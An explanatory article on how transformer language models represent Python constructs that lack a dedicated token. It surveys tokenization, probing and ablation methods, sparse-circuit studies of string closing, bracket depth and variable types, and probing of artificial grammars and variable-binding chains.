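# How transformer language models represent code constructs that lack a dedicated token

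## Code constructs, tokens and what it means to represent a construct

The grammar of a programming language divides a program into named units called *constructs*, such as assignments, loops and arithmetic operations. A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind current code assistants, receives the program as a sequence of *tokens*, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Some constructs correspond closely to one token. Python's `break` statement, which ends a loop early, consists of the single word `break`. Many other constructs have no token to themselves. An assignment contains "=", but so does a named argument in a function call. Interpretability researchers, who record and alter the internal activity of trained networks, study whether and how models represent these *tokenless constructs*.

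### Two lines as tokens and as trees

Two short pieces of Python contain most of the difficulty:

```python
total = a + b * 2
[x*x for x in xs if x > 0]
```

The first computes a value and stores it under the name `total`. The second is a *list comprehension*, which builds a list by looping: here, the squares of the positive members of `xs`. Python's own parser also starts from tokens, which, according to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* chapter, a separate component produces from the text. Apart from the marker for the end of a line, the first line has seven and the second thirteen:

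```
total   =   a   +   b   *   2
[   x   *   x   for   x   in   xs   if   x   >   0   ]
```

From these the parser builds an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), whose nodes are constructs. With the node names of the Python documentation's *ast* page, and without some minor fields, the trees look like this:

```
Assign
  target: Name total
  value:  BinOp
            left:  Name a
            op:    Add
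            right: BinOp
                     left:  Name b
                     op:    Mult
                     right: Constant 2

ListComp
  elt:        BinOp
                left:  Name x
                op:    Mult
                right: Name x
  generators: comprehension
                target: Name x
                iter:   Name xs
                ifs:    Compare
                          left:        Name x
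                          ops:         Gt
                          comparators: Constant 0
```

`BinOp` stands for a binary operation, one with two operands. In the first tree, six of the seven tokens each correspond to a leaf (three names, a constant and two operators), and the seventh, `=`, corresponds to `Assign`. Neither `BinOp` node has a token of its own. The plus sign corresponds to `Add`, which is only one child of the outer `BinOp`, the node that joins `a`, `Add` and `b * 2` into a unit. In the second tree, the brackets, `for`, `in` and `if` belong to `ListComp` and the `comprehension` clause inside it, while `BinOp` and `Compare` again have only their children's tokens.

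The stretches of text that nodes cover can overlap. `Assign` runs from `total` to `2`, the outer `BinOp` from `a` to `2`, and the inner one from `b` to `2`. All three end on the same token, and none begins with an operator.

### Keywords, shared symbols and unmarked grouping

`break` is the easy case because it is a *dedicated token*, meaning that in its grammatical role it marks only one construct. The parser builds a `Break` node only from this word. Mintlify's *lexical analysis*, a copy of the Python reference, lists `break` among the reserved words, which programmers cannot use as ordinary names.

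Most of the symbols and keywords in the two example lines have several jobs:

| Token | Job in the examples | Other jobs in Python |
|---|---|---|
| `=` | assignment | keyword argument, `f(b=c)`; default value of a parameter |
| `+` | addition | sign, `+x` |
| `*` | multiplication | unpacking a sequence, `f(*d)` |
| `[` | start of a list comprehension | list, `[1, 2, 3]`; subscript, `l[1]` |
| `for` | clause of a comprehension | `for` loop |
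| `in` | clause of a comprehension | loop header; membership test, `x in s` |
| `if` | filter in a comprehension | `if` statement; conditional expression, `a if b else c` |

A list comprehension shares even sequences of words with other constructs. The Python documentation's *Expressions* chapter defines it as square brackets around an expression with at least one `for` clause. That clause has the same syntax as the header of a `for` loop without the colon, so `for x in xs` can appear in both. The comprehension differs only in having a `for` clause that follows an expression directly inside an open square bracket. The start of a comprehension doesn't identify it, since `[x*x` could also continue as `, y*y]` and form an ordinary list.

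Some structure isn't marked by any token. In `a + b * 2`, Python's parser groups `b * 2` first, even without brackets, because `*` has higher precedence than `+`. If the programmer replaces `*` with another `+`, the parser groups `a + b` first, because `+` groups from left to right. The tokens `a + b` are identical in both versions, but whether they form a unit depends on the operator that follows them.

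Tokenless constructs, then, include those that share their symbols with other constructs and those, like the inner `BinOp`, whose extent no symbol shows. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026), a study of neurons in a small Python model, uses keywords as the criterion instead. It counts 19 of 43 AST node types as lacking a distinctive keyword, including `Assign`, `BinOp` and `ListComp`. The two criteria classify most constructs the same way, but there are exceptions. Wilam's list includes `Compare`, although `>` has no other use as a Python operator, and omits the `for` loop, even though comprehensions use the same keyword.

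### The model's tokens are not the parser's

A parser's tokens follow from the grammar, whereas a model's tokens depend on how often character sequences occur in a large body of text. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) describe the usual procedure, in which a training algorithm starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges them into longer fragments, guided by how often the fragments occur. Before any merging, fixed rules typically split the text, for instance at whitespace. The resulting *tokenizer* stays the same for the life of the model.

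This procedure can merge a symbol with the characters next to it. In one of their examples, a tokenizer splits the code fragment `:i+len(substring` into `:i`, `+len`, `(sub` and `string`, so the plus sign shares a token with the function name after it. Adding optional spaces after the operators doesn't change how Python parses the code, but the tokens become `:`, ` i`, `+`, ` len`, `(` and ` substring`, and the plus sign gets its own token.

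Such merges are common. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), a study of prompts that end partway through a token, sampled 200 snippets in each of six programming languages. It found that punctuation fell in the middle of a longer token at least half the time for every tokenizer tested except that of Google's Gemma models, where the rate was 16.98%. Vocabularies also differ between models. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3 and Llama 4, from the same developer, share less than half of their vocabularies.

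A list comprehension may begin with the token `[` in one file and with `[x` or `([` in another, where the tokenizer has merged the bracket with its neighbour. A study that looks for the construct at "the bracket token" will miss some cases, and which ones it misses depends on the model and the programmer's spacing. Whether a construct has a dedicated token also depends on the tokenizer, which may have separate entries for `break` with and without a leading space.

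### How a transformer could put the pieces together

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its *embedding*, from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. `+` and `+len` therefore start as unrelated rows, and any resemblance between them has to come from training. The embedding is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention and an MLP block.

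*Attention* moves information between positions. Leaving out normalisation, one attention head changes the residual stream $x_t$ at position $t$ as follows:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W x_s$$

The weights $\alpha_{ts}$ add up to one and depend on the contents of both positions; $W$ is a learned matrix. The sum stops at $t$, so a position receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

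The *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons. In the SwiGLU design, which many current models use, neuron $i$ first computes a single number, its activation $a_i$. *Kolpona* (2026), a paper on editing single neurons in models that write hardware designs, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

$$a_i = (p_i \cdot x)\; s(g_i \cdot x), \qquad s(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

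Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream at that position. The neuron computes how strongly $x$ points along each of two learned directions, $g_i$ and $p_i$. It applies the nonlinear function $s$ to the second value and multiplies the result by the first to get the activation $a_i$. It then adds $a_i u_i$ to the residual stream, where $u_i$ is a fixed output vector.

The word "neuron" has two meanings in the research on code constructs. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) uses it for a hidden unit, whose activation appears in the formula above. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam uses it for one coordinate of the block's output, $\sum_i a_i u_i$, to which every hidden unit in the block can contribute. Neuron counts under the two definitions therefore measure different things.

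After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. This objective does not refer to constructs such as `Assign` or `ListComp`, but the construct can affect which token is likely next. For example, a colon is likely after `for x in xs` in a loop header. If the same text appears inside an open square bracket, `]` or `if` is likely and a colon would be an error.

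A model could meet that requirement in steps. At `for`, the embedding identifies the keyword. An attention head brings in information from the earlier `[`, and other components indicate that no `]` has closed it. A neuron whose $g_i$ and $p_i$ respond to this combination then adds a new direction to the residual stream, which later layers can use as a sign of a comprehension. Real models may do something quite different. But an MLP neuron works at only one position, so any information it uses from other positions must first have passed through attention.

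Because attention flows only one way, the *read site*, the position where a researcher records activations, also matters. At the opening bracket of `[x*x for x in xs if x > 0]`, attention cannot reach the `for`, so activations there can reflect no more than a guess that a comprehension is coming. *CSP-Atlas* uses the last token of the prompt, on the grounds that attention has gathered information from the whole sequence by then. *Calibrated concept profiles* uses the first token of the construct.

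### Detecting tokens or representing constructs

Suppose a neuron is active whenever a program contains a `break` statement. Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* gives two rival explanations. The neuron may respond to the word `break` (the *token detection* hypothesis) or to the construct, a statement that leaves a loop (the *concept representation* hypothesis). Ordinary code cannot distinguish the two hypotheses because the word and the statement nearly always occur together. A model that tracks only the word will therefore have similar activations and make similar predictions to one that tracks the statement.

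They part company where the word appears without the statement. Wilam's *checker prompts* supply such cases: `msg = "for break results"` has the word inside a string, `x = 42 # break` has it in a comment, and `breakdown_count = 5` has it within a longer name. A token detector should respond to all of these and a construct representation to none. (Wilam writes that the hypotheses agree on "well-formed code", which is slightly too broad, since every checker prompt is itself valid Python.)

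When two constructs share a keyword, comparing code with strings and comments is not enough to distinguish them. A neuron that ignores `for` in strings might still respond to it equally in loops and in comprehensions. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam therefore also uses prompts in which the keyword has its other grammatical role, comparing loops with comprehensions as well as with strings and comments.

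With tokenless constructs the rival explanation changes shape. There may be no single word to detect, but there are combinations of words. A crude detector for list comprehensions could respond to any `[` with a `for` somewhere after it. This works on a great deal of real code, and fails on

```python
xs = [1, 2]
for x in xs:
    print(x)
```

where the bracket has closed before the loop begins. A better detector would require an open bracket. A better one still would ignore brackets inside strings, and would reject a `for` that belongs to a generator expression in a function call within the brackets. Each refinement brings the detector closer to the grammar, and at some point calling it a representation of the construct is simply correct. The dispute is really about which changes to the input a model's internal response survives, and a test can only rule out the shortcuts that its prompts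 expose.

*CSP-Atlas* describes the neuron sets of its 19 keywordless node types as inherently concept-driven, on the grounds that the token confound cannot arise without a keyword. But a neuron that responds to every "=" would be active on every assignment, so the confound can arise without a keyword. The missing keyword means only that nobody has run the corresponding control. *What, Where, and How*, a later study of two larger models by the same author, leaves tokenless constructs out of its inventory because they offer no contrast for such a control, which is safer.

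### Three claims in the word "represents"

"The model represents list comprehensions" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest is that the construct is *decodable*: someone who has the activations can work out whether the construct is present. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a small classifier or linear map trained on activations. In information theory, activations $R$ carry information about a feature $z$ when

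$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0,$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The philosopher Cameron Yetman uses this as the first of four conditions for representation; Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that the four together are enough, without claiming that each is necessary.

Decodability alone is weak evidence that a model represents a construct. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) repeats an argument from earlier work on probing: if different inputs always produce different activations, then anything that can be extracted from the input can also be extracted from the activations. A program's text determines its AST, so the activations over the whole sequence determine it too, even at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore succeed by doing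 the parsing itself. A probing result is evidence about the model only when the probe is too simple to do that and performs better on the model's activations than on the embeddings or an untrained network's activations.

A stronger claim is that *particular components respond* to the construct, meaning that these neurons are active when it is present and inactive on suitable controls. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) separates this question from decodability. The distinction matters because a probe can recover information spread thinly across thousands of neurons even if no single neuron is selective. A selective neuron may also have no effect on what the model predicts. *CSP-Atlas* supports only the claim that neurons respond selectively, since Wilam ran no interventions there and allows that some of the neurons may be epiphenomenal, meaning that they are active but don't affect the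 model's predictions.

The strongest claim is that *the model uses* those components. Yetman's other three conditions concern use: the system must be able to use the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the internal state must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. A walker uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

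The standard way to test whether a model uses certain components is *ablation*, in which researchers set those components to zero or to their average value and measure how the model's predictions change. Removing enough neurons of any kind makes a model worse, so *What, Where, and How* compares its ablations with the removal of equally large sets of other neurons. It also matters which predictions get worse. If the model uses certain neurons to represent list comprehensions, removing them should make it worse at predicting `]` or `if` after `for x in xs` inside an open bracket, but should have much less effect on its prediction of the colon after the same words in a loop header.

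## How models track nesting across tokens

To predict the `]` that ends a comprehension, a model has to track a bracket that may have opened many tokens earlier. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced how small Python models do this, one connection at a time, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They use *circuit* to mean a connected set of components that performs a task.

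### Sparse training and pruning

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to practically every coordinate, or *channel*, of the residual stream. Tracing a computation then means following thousands of small contributions. Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, tightening this limit gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder limit on activations leaves 1 in 4 nonzero. A neuron in such a model can use only a few channels, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

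Most of these models have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 channels wide. Their vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens. They were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models, some of which was deliberately simple and repetitive code.

The researchers then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. In some, a keyword determines the correct one. For example, a loop header continues with `in` if it began with `for` and with a colon if it began with `while`. In others, the answer depends on which structure is still open, such as a dictionary, where the next token is a colon, or a list, where it is a comma. In one task, the answer depends on a variable's type.

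For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of *nodes* that still performs it. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel; an *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept}),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction loss on the task and $\lambda$ sets the price of a node. It ablates every other node by freezing it at its average activation over the training data (*mean ablation*). The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation if the loss is in nats.

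At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it. In the prompts for this task, the opening quote shares a token with a parenthesis, so the model receives either `("` or `('`. Any number of tokens can follow before the string ends, and none of them shows which quote opened it.

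The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for both opening tokens, `("` and `('`, which marks that a string has begun. Another is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, which records the type of quote. In a later attention head, the first neuron's signal determines how much weight each earlier position gets ($\alpha_{ts}$ in the formula for attention), and the second's determines what the head copies from there ($W x_s$). The head's output at the end of the string is therefore positive or negative depending on the opening quote, and the model predicts the matching quote.

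The head attends to opening quotes in the same way at every position. Gao and colleagues checked this by replacing its query, the part of attention that depends on the current position, with a constant. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token over the whole training distribution, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query.

One of the channels that this head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere, even on code unrelated to the task. The channel therefore marks a region of the program, including tokens that contain no quote. The researchers say they picked this channel because it was unusually clean. The circuit uses nine of the four main components' 41 edges, and these nine don't fully explain the signal. The opening token stays in the context after the string closes, so something else presumably switches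 the signal off.

### Counting open brackets

Copying works for quotes because one earlier token contains the whole answer, but to track depth, a model has to combine evidence from several brackets. For example, after `[1, 2` the list ends with `]`, and after `[[1, 2], [3, 4` it ends with `]]`. Both `]]` and `],` are single tokens in the vocabulary of these models, and `],` would end a row without ending the list.

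Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit for this task to 7 nodes and 4 edges. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up into one value $v$, which is large at every opening bracket and negligible elsewhere. The head's query is almost zero, so it gives every token so far the same weight, and its output is a plain average:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} v_s \approx \frac{c_t}{t}\, v$$

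Here $c_t$ is the number of opening brackets among the first $t$ tokens. The head writes $d_t$ into a single channel of the residual stream, which combines information from across the context into one number at the current position.

The model still has to turn that number into a choice between two tokens. A head in layer 4 uses $d_t$ as its query $q_t$. This head has an *attention sink*, a learned constant $b$ in the denominator of the attention weights, so its weights on real tokens can add up to less than one:

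$$A_t = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} e^{q_t k_s}}{e^{b} + \sum_{s \le t} e^{q_t k_s}}$$

The head compares the keys $k_s$ with its query. When $d_t$ is small, the constant dominates and the head contributes almost nothing. Once $d_t$ is large enough, nearly all the attention falls on real tokens and the head writes a signal that favours `]]`.

A small example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that $v = 1$, that each `[` is a separate token, and that the model predicts `]]` whenever the average exceeds 0.15. (The threshold is invented, and the real one is less abrupt.)

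| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Short flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

Changing the threshold would not help, because the short flat list and the long nested one have the same average but need different answers. The circuit measures the density of opening brackets, which tracks depth only among inputs of similar length. As described, the circuit also doesn't subtract anything when a bracket closes. This can be useful in a list with many short rows, because each new row adds an opening bracket and slows the decline of the average.

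Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors, then observed both. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. Lengthening a nested list made it predict `]` instead of `]]`, an effect they call *context dilution*. The errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Context dilution affected the pruned model, the full model, and dense models of similar capability.

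The comment works like one of Wilam's checker prompts. By that test, this circuit's input is token detection, because a bracket in a comment counts as much as one that is part of the program's syntax. The resulting count is still useful for predicting code, since most brackets in most programs are part of the syntax.

The figure of 7 nodes somewhat understates how much of the model is involved. Attention in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, apparently amplifying what layer 2 has written. The researchers removed this layer-3 contribution by hand and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate. This was partly justified, because replacing the contribution with a linear function of the layer-2 signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. But the parts left out of the simplified description include 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons.

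More generally, the pruning algorithm accepts any small set of nodes that performs the task, and the full network may perform it in another way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and argued that the extracted circuits do not reflect the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues themselves call mean ablation an imperfect measure. They found it much harder to pass a stricter test that replaces each discarded node's activation with values drawn at random from the training data. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because the unpruned model makes the particular mistakes one would expect from the circuit.

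### Nesting one weight at a time

If models keep track of open strings and brackets, some weights may matter only inside those strings and brackets. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single MLP weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. To test the description, they restored the weight only where the function returned true. If the description is accurate, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only in the other places should recover little.

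Of the nonzero weights sampled, 15.0% had a description that remained accurate on new code. The rate was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

One weight in the string-closing circuit suppresses the closing quote while a string is still open. Describing it accurately requires context, because a `"` alone doesn't reveal whether it opens or closes a string. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, on a scale where 0.75 counts as success. With access to the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

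None of the descriptions amounted to "inside an open string", and even the longer ones rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens. This fits the circuits above, where attention connects distant positions and the sampled MLP weights act locally. But it is weak evidence, because the functions took only a short window of text as input and could not easily express anything that persists across a prompt. A weight that responded to nesting would probably have been labelled uninterpretable.

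### Grammars whose inner nodes have no token

Unlike nesting in brackets or quotes, a `BinOp` node has no token that marks where it begins. To test whether a transformer can recover such nodes, several researchers have used artificial languages generated by a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that expand one symbol into a sequence of others until only tokens remain. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, only the leaves of the resulting tree are observable data; the internal nodes are hidden. In an artificial language, the experimenter knows every hidden node and can ensure that no token reveals it.

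Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built grammars with seven levels, from a root at level 1 to the tokens at level 7. In the hardest grammar, every level below the root has three symbols, so the only tokens are `1`, `2` and `3`. In one of their grammars, symbol 8 can expand to `1 2` and symbol 9 to `1 2 1`. After reading `1 2`, a parser cannot determine whether this is a complete 8 or the beginning of a 9. This kind of ambiguity occurs at every level, and strings are typically 200 to 300 tokens long.

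They trained models of the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, to predict the next token, without giving them the trees. Then they fitted linear probes to the activations of the last layer. At each position, the probes had to name the node that the token belonged to at every level (its *ancestors*) and say whether a node of that level ended there. These are the accuracies for the hardest grammar, in per cent, for a model with relative position encoding and an untrained network of the same design:

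| Level of the node | 6 (next to the tokens) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 (next to the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, trained | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Ancestor, untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| End of node, trained | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| End of node, untrained | 91.7 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

The ancestor results are impressive, since training the network raises the probe's accuracy at level 4 from 44.6% to 94.8%. The figures for node endings near the root are much less informative, because large nodes rarely end and a probe can score 99.4% on an untrained network. Accuracy on large nodes was lower with GPT-2's original position encoding, at 85.9% for ancestors at level 2.

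These probes combined activations from the entire string, including tokens the model had not yet processed at the position in question. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran a narrower test at positions where a node ends, restricting the probe to that position, or to it and its immediate neighbours. The probe still identified the node accurately. Ancestors closer to the root became decodable only in deeper layers.

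In these models, then, the identity of a completed node is available at or right next to its last token. If code models work similarly, the final `2` in `total = a + b * 2` should carry information about the assignment and both binary operations, because all three end there. The plus sign would be a poor place to look for the outer `BinOp`, because the model has not yet read the right operand at that point.

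How the information gets to the last token is less certain. A classical parser builds larger nodes from adjacent smaller ones. If $D(i,j,a)$ means that tokens $i+1$ to $j$ form a node of type $a$, and the grammar has a rule $a \to b\,c$, then

$$D(i,k,b) \land D(k,j,c) \;\Rightarrow\; D(i,j,a).$$

To apply this step at token $j$, a model needs information from token $k$, where the left part ended. Allen-Zhu and Li took each attention weight and subtracted the average weight between tokens the same distance apart. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of adjacent nodes, as this step requires. They take this as strong evidence that transformers largely mimic this kind of algorithm, called *dynamic programming*.

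One of their own comparisons weakens that conclusion. They also trained a model whose attention ignores the input, with each head averaging over a fixed number of preceding tokens, from 1 to 255. Its ancestor accuracies from level 6 to level 2 were 100, 98.2, 95.8, 93.2 and 93.5, as good as those of the model with learned attention. Selective attention to the ends of nodes is therefore unnecessary for making the nodes decodable. It may still help with prediction, since the fixed-attention model diverged from the true distribution more than twice as much (0.00112 against 0.00043). The comparison also shows that averaging can do more than the bracket circuit suggests. A single average over the whole context loses track of length, but later layers can combine averages over many windows.

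The artificial tokens were cleaner than real ones, so Allen-Zhu and Li added a version in which each of the three leaf symbols could appear as any token from a set. The sets overlapped and were drawn from a vocabulary of 300 tokens. After training, tokens from the same set had similar embeddings. In the same way, a code model could learn that `+` and `+len` have something in common.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that suitable transformer weights exist for grammars of fixed depth without recursion. This result is compatible with the idea that models encode hierarchical structure as linear directions. The proof doesn't show that training finds such weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li's probes are evidence that it can.

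### From small models to production models

Allen-Zhu and Li chose their artificial grammars for their ambiguity, which makes them harder to parse than Python. They note that a parser can process Python greedily, whereas their strings require global planning. In other respects the grammars are much easier. Their depth is fixed, and a node never contains another of its own type, whereas a Python list can contain lists to any depth. They also have no variable names or comments, and no tokenizer merges a symbol with its neighbours. The results show that next-token training can make tokenless nodes linearly decodable, but researchers have to test a given code model on code to find out whether it has learned Python's nodes.

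The main obstacle for the sparse circuits is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable capability, and they consider it infeasible to interpret frontier models fully this way. They hope instead that sparse and dense models share recurring mechanisms. They released the weights of their sparse models, and Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* catalogues constructs in one of those models.

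Besides the shared failure on long lists, Gao and colleagues report a preliminary experiment on a four-layer dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps called *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they shifted the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. Another channel in the sparse model stays strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Shifting it in the same way made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker. These interventions show that the dense model uses something corresponding to these channels. They don't show that it has the same circuit, and the sparse model had been trained to match it.

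It may also be practical to trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary models, without sparse training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to decompose activations.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the bracket circuit is present in larger models. A model that reliably closes long nested lists cannot rely on one uncorrected average; it would need to adjust for length or keep track of closing brackets. Even without access to a model's activations, researchers can test whether it depends on the average. If they lengthen a list's innermost row while keeping its depth fixed, a model that does should become steadily less likely to predict `]]`.

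## How models represent assignments and variable bindings

After reading `x = set()`, a model could represent two different things. One is that the line is an assignment, the construct for which Python's parser builds an `Assign` node. The other is that `x` now refers to a set. This is the *binding* that the assignment creates. Construct and binding can occur separately, as these examples show (suppose that `x` has no value beforehand):

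| | Afterwards, `x` is a set | Afterwards, `x` is not a set |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x = set()` | `x = ""` |
| Another construct | `for x in [set()]:` | `f(x=set())` |

The loop binds `x` to a set without an `Assign` node. The function call has `x`, `=` and `set()` in the same order as the assignment, but it passes a named argument and does not change the caller's `x`. A representation of the assignment construct should therefore be present for `x = set()` and `x = ""` and absent for `f(x=set())`. A representation of the variable binding should be present for `x = set()` and for the loop, and should change when the value becomes `""`.

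Representing the construct and the binding could both help a model predict code. The construct affects what can come next, since a new line can follow `x = set()`, while `f(x=set()` needs a comma or a closing parenthesis. The binding becomes relevant whenever the program mentions `x` again, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. Nearly all the experiments on assignments concern these later mentions.

### Retrieving a variable's type

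Besides the circuits for quotes and brackets, Gao and colleagues traced a circuit that tracks a variable's type. In the prompts, the program sets `current = set()` or `current = ""` and later mentions `current` again. The model then has to choose between `.add`, a set method, and `+=`, which extends a string, and neither works on the other type.

The model can't get the answer from the first `current`, because that token comes before `set()`. The type is available only from the token `set()` or `""` onwards, and nothing in that token shows which variable it belongs to. The circuit solves this in two steps:

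1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At `set()`, it copies in the embedding of `current`, so this position now contains both the type and the name.
2. A head in layer 6 starts from the later `current`. It uses the name as its query and compares it with the keys of earlier positions. The copied name makes the `set()` position match, and the head brings the type from there to the last position, where the model predicts `.add`.

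In symbols, let $n$ be the embedding of the name, $v$ the embedding of `set()`, $s$ the position of `set()` and $t$ the last position. Leaving out normalisation and everything else that the layers write,

$$x_s = v + W n, \qquad \text{score}_{ts} = q(n) \cdot k(W n), \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha_{ts}\, W' v.$$

The attention head uses the variable's name to select the position it attends to, and retrieves the variable's type from that position. This works like a lookup table whose entries are spread throughout the program.

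The circuit uses four query and key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are more cautious about this circuit than about the one for quotes. They call circuits of this kind partially interpretable, say they "believe" the model uses this algorithm, and doubt that anyone could understand the circuit without prompts written for the task.

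The ablation evidence for the variable-type circuit is also less specific. The nodes kept after pruning are enough to perform the task, but it is less certain that the full model needs them, because the researchers report the damage from removing circuits only for their tasks in general. They also didn't use this circuit to predict new errors, although they did so with the bracket circuit.

Drori's replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows how pruning can mislead. In one of its tasks, a model completes an English sentence about two people with "him" or "her", matching the person named first. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the other pronoun. Across many runs, pruning often produced a circuit that failed when both people had the same gender,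 although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% then. Drori did not examine the variable-type circuit, where the corresponding shortcut would be to ignore the variable's name. The pruning algorithm penalizes every node, so it presumably kept the channels for the name because the circuit did worse without them. But the variable is always called `current` in this task, so it is unclear whether the same channels work for other names.

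The circuit, as described, does not depend on `=`. The layer-4 head attends to recent tokens regardless of their grammatical relation. If the description is complete, `f(current=set())` should have the same effect as `current = set()`, and the model should favor `.add` after the next `current` even though no assignment has taken place. The circuit retrieves a binding, but no one has shown that it identifies the construct that created the binding.

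### Following a chain of assignments

A variable's value can depend on several assignments, as in `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on programs containing such chains. Each program has 16 assignments and a final query such as `#z:`, and the model must output the digit `z` stands for. Variables are single letters, values are single digits, and each character is one token. Finding the answer requires following one to four assignments, or *hops*. The other assignments form chains that are separate from the relevant one or branch off from it. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and the training set contained 450,000 programs.

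Learning went through three phases, which recurred with all six random seeds:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | The digit is often on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, finally over 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase works because the program generator tends to put the start of a long chain near the top.

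To see how the finished model follows a chain, Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different digit at the start of the chain, then copied one activation from the second run into the first. If the model then gave the new digit, that activation must have carried it. In the example above, the digit moves from `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, then to the `z` in the query and finally to the colon, where the model gives its answer. These moves happen in successive layers, and a few attention heads are responsible for most of them. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and the third hop, so the model seems to use similar representations at different points in the chain.

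The model also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the model often moved the digit directly to the colon in the earliest layers. This shortcut made accuracy on first-line answers fall sharply in programs of unfamiliar length, those with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. When the answer was further down, the model remained accurate even on chains of 13 hops, more than three times the longest in training.

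Copying activations between two runs can reveal only what differs between them. Wu and colleagues changed a digit and kept all the names, so their experiment shows how the digit moves through the model but not how the model finds the right line. Gao and colleagues likewise note that, in their task, swapping activations between paired prompts that use the same variable name misses the components that carry the name. This is one reason they preferred mean ablation.

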